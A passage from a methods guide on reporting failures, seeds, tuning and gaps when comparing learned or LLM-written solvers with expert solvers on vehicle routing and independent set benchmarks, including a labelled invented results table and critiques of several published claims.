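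Conventions for reporting failures are the hardest to reconcile. Ba and colleagues count failures separately, whereas Feng and colleagues give each one a gap of 100% and a time of 3,600 seconds, so a network that runs out of memory after ten seconds is recorded as having run for an hour. Kool and colleagues ranked competing teams on each version of the problem and averaged the two ranks. On the version where orders arrive during the day, one finalist had an average cost of about 90 million, probably because of a penalty for failed instances, while the other nine had between 349,000 and 371,000. Because the scoring used ranks, the outlier only put that team last on that version.

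Ranks also hide the size of a lead. The best team led the second by 0.008% on the standard version and by 2.7% on the version with arriving orders, but each lead counted as one place. For a research paper, it is better to report the gap with a count of failures, as recommended earlier.

A paper that reports a primal integral should include the formula, because the term has more than one definition. The primal integral described earlier uses primal gaps, whereas Berto and colleagues use the same name for the average relative gap over the run.

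### A minimum list

Some of these items fit in a table and the rest can go in an appendix or a data file.

1. The instance files and the rule for computing distances, because a random seed may not recreate the instances and rounding changes the gap.
2. The source, date and cost of each best known solution, so that readers can recompute the gaps when someone improves a record.
3. The version and settings of every solver, including the expert solvers. Old code can be hard to run: Ma and colleagues recommend version 1.7 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, for the solver DIMES and version 2.1 for most others. Operations Research's *Replication Tutorial* (2025) classes code without a list of the software it depends on as not reproducible, and recommends a file that fixes exact versions.
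4. The tuning effort for each side, as the number of settings tried, the computing time and the instances used. In their conference slides, Feng and colleagues warn that a reported gain may come from more effort spent on the new method than on its rivals.
5. The processor and GPU models, the number of cores and the memory. Readers need them to convert the times, and to judge whether an out-of-memory failure would happen on their own machine.
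6. The time per instance, including all preparation such as generating a heatmap, because a batch total hides it.
7. The number of failures and their causes. More memory may cure one kind of failure, but a solution that overloads a van means that the solver or its code has a flaw.
8. The number of training seeds and the number of run seeds, given separately because they measure different sources of variation.
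9. What the number after the plus-or-minus sign denotes, including what varied, because the possible meanings give very different numbers.
10. The average cost for every solver on every instance, and preferably the best and worst too. Other researchers can then run paired tests, split the instances by size or add a new solver to the comparison.
11. The solutions themselves, for example the order of visits on each route. Anyone can then check the constraints and recompute the cost in seconds, without a GPU.

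Publishing the solutions takes little storage. A CVRP solution with 1,000 customers takes about 4 kilobytes as plain text, so 3,000 of them would fit in about 12 megabytes. A company that wants to keep its code private can still publish them, because they reveal little about the method. Readers can use them to verify that the solutions are valid and the reported objective values are correct, but only someone with the code can check the running times.

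Ma and colleagues released their solutions for all the benchmark's datasets, and a Stanford lab has since used them to calculate the objective value on 35,578 instances without rerunning any network.

### An invented example

The three solvers and all the numbers in this example are invented. The test set has 100 CVRP instances with 200 to 1,000 customers and whole-number distances. The best known solutions are those listed in a public library on 1 November 2026. Each solver had 60 seconds per instance, and the researchers tuned all three under the same limit on 50 other instances.

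| Invented results | Learned solver | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Hardware | 1 GPU, 1 CPU core | 1 CPU core | 1 CPU core |
| Training time per network | 40 hours | none | none |
| Tuning | 30 settings, 25 hours | 78 settings, 65 hours | 78 settings, 65 hours |
| Training seeds | 5 | none | none |
| Run seeds | 2 per network | 10 | 10 |
| Failed instances | 2 (out of memory) | 0 | 0 |
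| Average gap on the 98 instances that all three solved | 0.62% ± 0.06 | 0.31% ± 0.01 | 0.94% ± 0.01 |
| Average gap on all 100 instances | not available | 0.32% | 0.96% |
| Learned solver's gap minus the expert's, in percentage points | | 0.31 (0.24 to 0.38) | −0.32 (−0.39 to −0.25) |

The number after each ± is the sample standard deviation of the average gap, over the five networks for the learned solver and over the ten run seeds for the expert solvers. The brackets contain 95% intervals, which reflect almost entirely the spread between the five networks. The intervals apply only to these 98 instances. The expert solvers got 65 hours of tuning to match the learned solver's 40 hours of training and 25 of tuning.

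The table would justify these two sentences:

> Each solver had 60 seconds per instance. On the 98 instances that all three solved, the learned solver, running on a GPU, had an average gap 0.31 percentage points larger than that of Expert A on one CPU core (95% interval 0.24 to 0.38) and 0.32 points smaller than that of Expert B (0.25 to 0.39). The learned solver ran out of memory on the other two instances, which both expert solvers solved in every run.

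A headline such as "our solver outperforms a leading expert solver" would be true of Expert B, but it would leave out Expert A, the stronger of the two. The table doesn't support a claim about speed, because all three solvers had the same time limit and nobody measured how quickly Expert A reached a gap of 0.62%.

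## Checking a claim to match or beat an expert solver

Researchers who write that a learned solver "matches expert performance" can mean at least six different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Optimal on small instances | A proven optimum for every instance, and the expert solver's time on the same instances |
| Within x% on the training distribution | New instances from the same source, several trained networks, and a reference that is optimal or nearly so |
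| As good in the same time | The strongest expert solver for that instance size, the same time limit, and an equivalence test with a margin fixed beforehand |
| Nearly as good, but faster | The expert solver's result after the learned solver's running time, and a limit on the loss of quality fixed beforehand |
| Better on some instances | Results for every instance over several runs, and a way to recognise the favourable instances before solving them |
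| A new best known solution | The solution itself, a check that it is valid, the date of the old record, and the computing time |

A claim to be optimal on small instances is at best a claim to match the expert solver, as the section on test instances explained. On the training distribution, the gap to the expert can depend heavily on the choice of instances, even if the training and test data match. In tests by Wu and colleagues, LwD was trained on random graphs that matched the test graphs. Its independent sets were 0.1% smaller than those of KaMIS on graphs with 300 vertices and an average of 10 neighbours per vertex, but 4% smaller on graphs with 3,000 vertices and an average of 30 neighbours, so a claim to be "within 1% of KaMIS" would be true only of the smaller graphs.

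The easiest claim to support is that a solver is better on some instances, because two good heuristics with different designs nearly always beat each other somewhere. In *Enhancing CVRP Solver through LLM-driven Automatic Heuristic Design*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite one part of AILS, the heuristic that AILS-II is based on. Over 30 runs per instance, their solver was significantly better than HGS on 40 of the 100 X instances and significantly worse on 38.

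### FunSearch against HGS

The section on seeds mentioned the claim by Feng and colleagues that FunSearch outperforms HGS on FrontierCO's hard CVRP set, with a gap of 6.52% ± 2.67 against 6.74% ± 2.50. This is a claim about quality in equal time, and the set-up suits it, because both solvers had an hour per instance on one CPU core. (An asterisk next to HGS's time would normally mark a failure. But one failure, counted as 100%, would have put HGS's average at 10% or more, so the asterisk is probably a mistake.)

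Whether the lead of 0.22 points is significant depends on how much the ten paired differences vary, which the published averages and standard deviations don't determine. For a paired t-test to find the lead significant, the differences would need a standard deviation below about 0.3 points. Given the published figures, that requires a correlation above 0.99 between the two solvers' gaps. On the eight X instances used earlier to illustrate the Wilcoxon test, the gaps of two versions of HGS had a correlation of 0.98. The gaps of FunSearch's program, an iterated local search, would have to be more closely correlated with those of HGS than an older version's were. The lead is therefore almost certainly not significant, though the results for each instance would be needed to settle the question.

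This was also one of 48 comparisons between a program written by a language model and an expert solver (three search methods on sixteen test sets). The program had the smaller average gap in three of them, and Feng and colleagues describe two of these as successes in the text.

HGS was also an unsuitable baseline for instances of this size. Queiroga and colleagues quote a notice that comes with the HGS code, which says Vidal calibrated the solver for up to 1,000 customers and did not design it for very large instances. The smallest instance in the hard set has 3,000 customers.

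The survey by Ba and colleagues includes a stronger solver, AILS-II, tested on the same ten instances as FunSearch. Florian Arnold and two co-authors modelled these instances on parcel delivery in Belgium and published them in 2019. The survey calls them Set AGS, and its eleven CVRP instances with 1,000 customers or more are these ten and one from the X set. AILS-II had an average gap of 1.58% over the eleven, so its average over the ten Belgian instances was at most 1.74%, the figure if its gap on the X instance was zero. That is about a quarter of FunSearch's gap.

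The comparison needs care because the two studies used different gap measures and time limits. Ba and colleagues used relative gaps, but that accounts for only about half a percentage point, since a primal gap of 6.5% is a relative gap of 7.0%. The time limits are a bigger problem, because AILS-II was allowed a third of a second per customer, which is more than an hour on every instance with more than 10,800 customers.

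The four Belgian instances with fewer than 10,000 customers avoid this problem, because AILS-II had less than an hour on each. Its average gap on those four was at most 2.0%. FunSearch's results on the same four are not public, but its ten gaps have a mean of 6.52% and a standard deviation of 2.67, so any four of them must average at least 3.2%. So AILS-II did better on these instances in less time, unless its processor was much faster.

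The results support the claim that a program from one FunSearch search did about as well as HGS in an hour, on ten instances much larger than HGS was meant for. This is respectable for a program that a language model wrote in 64 rounds, and the best neural solver on the same set had a gap of 11.35%. The results aren't evidence that the program beats the best expert solver, and a claim that it equals HGS would need an equivalence test, which requires per-instance results.

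### Self-Refine against KaMIS

The other success Feng and colleagues mention is Self-Refine, which they say surpasses KaMIS on the easy independent set instances. Its average gap over 36 graphs was 1.30%, compared with 1.51% for KaMIS.

Self-Refine's average lead of 0.21 percentage points over 36 graphs adds up to 7.6 points. On a graph whose largest independent set has 13 vertices, missing one vertex gives a gap of 1/13, or 7.7%, so the whole lead could come from one vertex on one graph.

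The graphs do include sets that small. They come from a DIMACS challenge on cliques, which are sets of vertices that are all joined to one another. Removing every edge and joining every pair that had no edge turns a graph's cliques into independent sets. The largest DIMACS graph has 4,000 vertices, and its largest known clique has 18. FrontierCO lists these graphs as having up to 7,995,464 vertices, but this is evidently a count of edges, because it is exactly twice the number of edges in the largest graph after the swap.

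KaMIS's reported standard deviation of 0.43 points, which would make it far more consistent than Self-Refine at 3.89, is almost certainly a misprint. With that value and an average gap of 1.51%, no graph could have a gap above 4.1%, and at most two could have a gap of zero. If the best known set has 24 vertices or fewer, the gap is either zero or at least 1/24, which is 4.2%. At most two of the 36 graphs could then have sets that small, but the DIMACS collection has about a dozen. A true value of about 4.3 would fit much better. Both solvers probably found the best known set on most graphs and did badly on a few, so the comparison depends on a handful of graphs.

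The running times also differ. Self-Refine's program used the full hour on every graph, while KaMIS had a geometric mean time of 223 seconds, about a sixteenth of that. Self-Refine's program was meant to search until the limit and may have found its final set early, so KaMIS wasn't necessarily 16 times faster. To compare them at equal time, researchers could restart KaMIS with new run seeds until the hour was over and keep the best set.

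KaMIS may not be the strongest expert solver for these graphs either. Its reduction rules work best when many vertices have few neighbours, which is rare in the denser graphs. Self-Refine's program also shrinks the graph, then uses an exact clique algorithm if the remaining graph is small. Since the graphs come from a clique benchmark, a specialist clique solver would be a natural addition to the comparison.

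On the hard set of 16 graphs, KaMIS had an average gap of 2.65% after a geometric mean of 274 seconds, and Self-Refine had 4.02% after an hour. KaMIS's lead is about four times its standard error, even without pairing the results. Self-Refine's program used much more running time to roughly tie with KaMIS on 36 small graphs, and it did clearly worse on the 16 harder ones.

### Small leads over strong solvers

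Some recent claims rest on better comparisons. In *VRPAgent* (2025), a language model writes parts of a routing heuristic, which then runs on one CPU core against HGS, SISR and other expert solvers, with time limits where possible. On problems with 1,000 and 2,000 customers, the heuristic had the best average for every type of routing problem tested, leading SISR by up to about 0.3%. The lead over SISR was significant for every problem type and size in paired Wilcoxon tests.

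The claim to beat SISR is therefore well supported. For the plain CVRP, though, the comparison leaves out AILS-II. In the two-hour runs by Queiroga and colleagues on the XL set, AILS-II had a lower average cost than SISR on all 21 instances with fewer than 2,000 customers, by 0.32% on average. VRPAgent's lead over SISR is no larger than that, so these results don't show whether VRPAgent would beat AILS-II.

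Xie and colleagues compared their solver with AILS-II. They used GPT-4o to write a new rule for choosing which customers to remove from a solution. The best version starts from a random customer and removes others within a slowly widening circle. With three seconds per customer, the solver's average gap on the X set was 0.0672%, compared with 0.0702% for AILS-II. It was significantly better on nine instances, significantly worse on one, and not significantly different on 90.

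The evidence for Xie and colleagues' claim of superior performance is weak. They selected the language model's rule on ten instances from the X set, which they also used for testing. When they put a simple hand-written rule that removes a customer's nearest neighbours into the same program, its average gap was 0.0687%. The language model's rule was significantly better on three instances and worse on two, so the two rules were practically equally good on the X set.

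The evidence on the Belgian instances is better. Over ten runs each, the new solver had a smaller average gap than AILS-II, which is the right solver to compare against at that size, and none of these instances had been used to select the rule. But the hand-written rule was not tested there, so the improvement may not come from the language model.

Xie and colleagues also report new best known solutions for eight of the ten Belgian instances and one X instance. Readers can check such claims against the public record. After the XL competition in early 2026, Queiroga and colleagues still dated the last improvement on the X set to June 2021, so CVRPLib had not listed Xie and colleagues' X solution by then. Records on the Belgian instances don't last long. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) list better solutions for four of the ten on 16 November.

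### A claim that holds up

*A Three-Tier Cooperative Search Framework with LLM-Evolved Components* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won the XL competition for a team from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong. The team reports that it held the best known solution for 51 of the 100 instances at the end, and the final table published by Queiroga and colleagues confirms this count. The next team held 27.

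The platform's automatic checks rule out invalid routes and wrong costs. The competition was also strong, since the eight heuristics that produced the starting solutions had a combined 40 days of processor time per instance, and other teams had the same 30 days to find better solutions. The organisers published the instances on the day the competition began, and the team had already developed its components on separate instances.

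One success is enough to set a record, so seeds and averages don't matter, but the amount of computation does. An and colleagues report it in full, at up to 426 days of processor time per instance and about 117 years in total.

The claim is narrow, and the evidence doesn't show that the system is better than AILS-II in equal time. Its 17 variants of AILS-II, HGS and FILO2 run side by side and exchange solutions, using about ten times the computation that went into the starting solutions.

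The second is that the language model caused the win. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote components for four of the 17 variants. The team scored each candidate component by running it for an hour on solutions that AILS-II had already spent five days improving, so the search favoured components that help late in a long run. In the first two days of the competition, the two variants with a new rule for accepting worse solutions had the highest improvement ratios, 28% and 29%. From day 3 to day 12, ordinary HGS had the highest ratio, starting from good solutions that other variants had found. The ratios add up to more than 100% in several periods, so they aren't exact shares of the improvement. The team didn't run the system without the four variants, which would have shown how much they contributed.

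It is fair to say that, as of February 2026, a system combining three expert solvers with some components written by a language model had found the best known solutions for 51 of 100 new instances in an open competition. The claim needs the date because by early November other people had beaten at least two of the 51, the solutions for XL-n4153-k291 and XL-n4738-k487, each by less than 0.01%.
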